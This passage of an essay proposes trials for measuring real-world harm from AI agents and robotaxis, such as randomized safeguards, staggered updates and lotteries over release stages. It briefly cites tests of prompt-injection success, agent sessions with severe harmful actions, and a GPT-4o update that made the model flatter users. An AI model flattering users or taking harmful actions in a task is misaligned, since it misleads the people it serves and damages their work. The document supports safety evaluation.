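Most published evidence on agents comes from tests. Anthropic has measured how often prompt injections succeed and how often people approve a planted dangerous command. Its closest figure to an outcome in ordinary use is the share of flagged coding sessions that contained a severe harmful action. Nobody can calculate harm per task from that share, because it excludes sessions that the safety system didn't flag.

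None of these studies measures the rate of actual harm in ordinary work and compares it with how much harm people would have caused doing the same work. They also don't compare customers who received an update early with similar customers who received it late. OpenAI first gave a small group the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, but the result it described was that those users seemed to like it.

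Developers could probably learn more about outcomes from data they already hold. Anthropic has searched its transcripts for unauthorized intrusions, so it could also search them for deleted files or unwanted payments. It would also need reports from customers, since a transcript may end before anyone discovers the damage.

### Studies that could settle it

Robotaxi companies already enter cities one at a time, so researchers could compare the change in ambulance delays after robotaxis arrive in one city with the change over the same months in similar cities that don't have them yet. The cities without robotaxis would show how much delays would have changed anyway, for instance because of a wet winter. Total injuries would be a poor measure. In the places and years that IIHS examined, Waymo's driverless miles were about 0.02% of human miles, so even robotaxis that never crashed would barely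 have changed a city's total.

Such a study would test the effect of robotaxis. To test the effect of staging, a company would have to vary the stages. It could choose by lottery which of the cities it already considers ready get a longer period with safety drivers. A lottery keeps the company from choosing the hardest cities for the longer period, which would make the longer period look dangerous.

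Injury crashes are too rare for a comparison between two groups of cities to be practical. At Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, detecting a 25% difference with reasonable confidence would take about 330 million driverless miles in each group. At four million miles a week across both groups, the study would last more than three years, and the software would change throughout. Researchers would need a more common outcome, such as hard braking or cars getting stuck, and evidence that it predicts injuries.

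Waymo could learn more from its software updates by installing them on cars in random order. It installed its school bus fix over about two weeks. A random order would have let it compare cars with and without the fix on the same streets during the same period, using recordings of every stopped school bus they met. When the old software is known to be dangerous, a random order is acceptable only if the company couldn't have updated all the cars sooner.

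Software makes random assignment much easier. A developer could give each customer one of two promising safeguards at random and compare harmful actions per task. If one safeguard allows harm in one task in 10,000 and the other in one in 20,000, about 500,000 tasks with each would usually be enough to detect the difference. With 10,000 users in each group, each doing ten tasks a day, that would take five days, or about seven weeks if staff noticed only a tenth of the harm.

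The developer should assign whole companies to each safeguard, because colleagues share files and one person's agent can damage another's work. The people who judge whether an action was harmful shouldn't know which safeguard was in place. A trial like this measures everyday mistakes well, but it could miss attacks, because an attacker may ignore the agent for months and then attack everyone at once.

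Testing the staged release itself is slower, because each release is only one data point, however many people use it. A developer could randomly assign half of its updates to a quick release and half to a longer one with an extra review. If serious faults reached all users in 10% of the quick releases and 5% of the longer ones, it would take about 430 updates of each kind to detect the difference reliably. A company that ships 50 updates a year would need 17 years to do this, though 17 such companies could finish in a year if they agreed beforehand on what counts as a serious fault and let someone else analyse the results.

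The trial would also have to count harm caused by waiting, since an update may repair a dangerous fault and customers on the slow path would keep the old version for longer. The lottery should exclude urgent repairs and updates that give an agent major new powers. The results would then apply only to routine updates, but companies release these most often and review them least.
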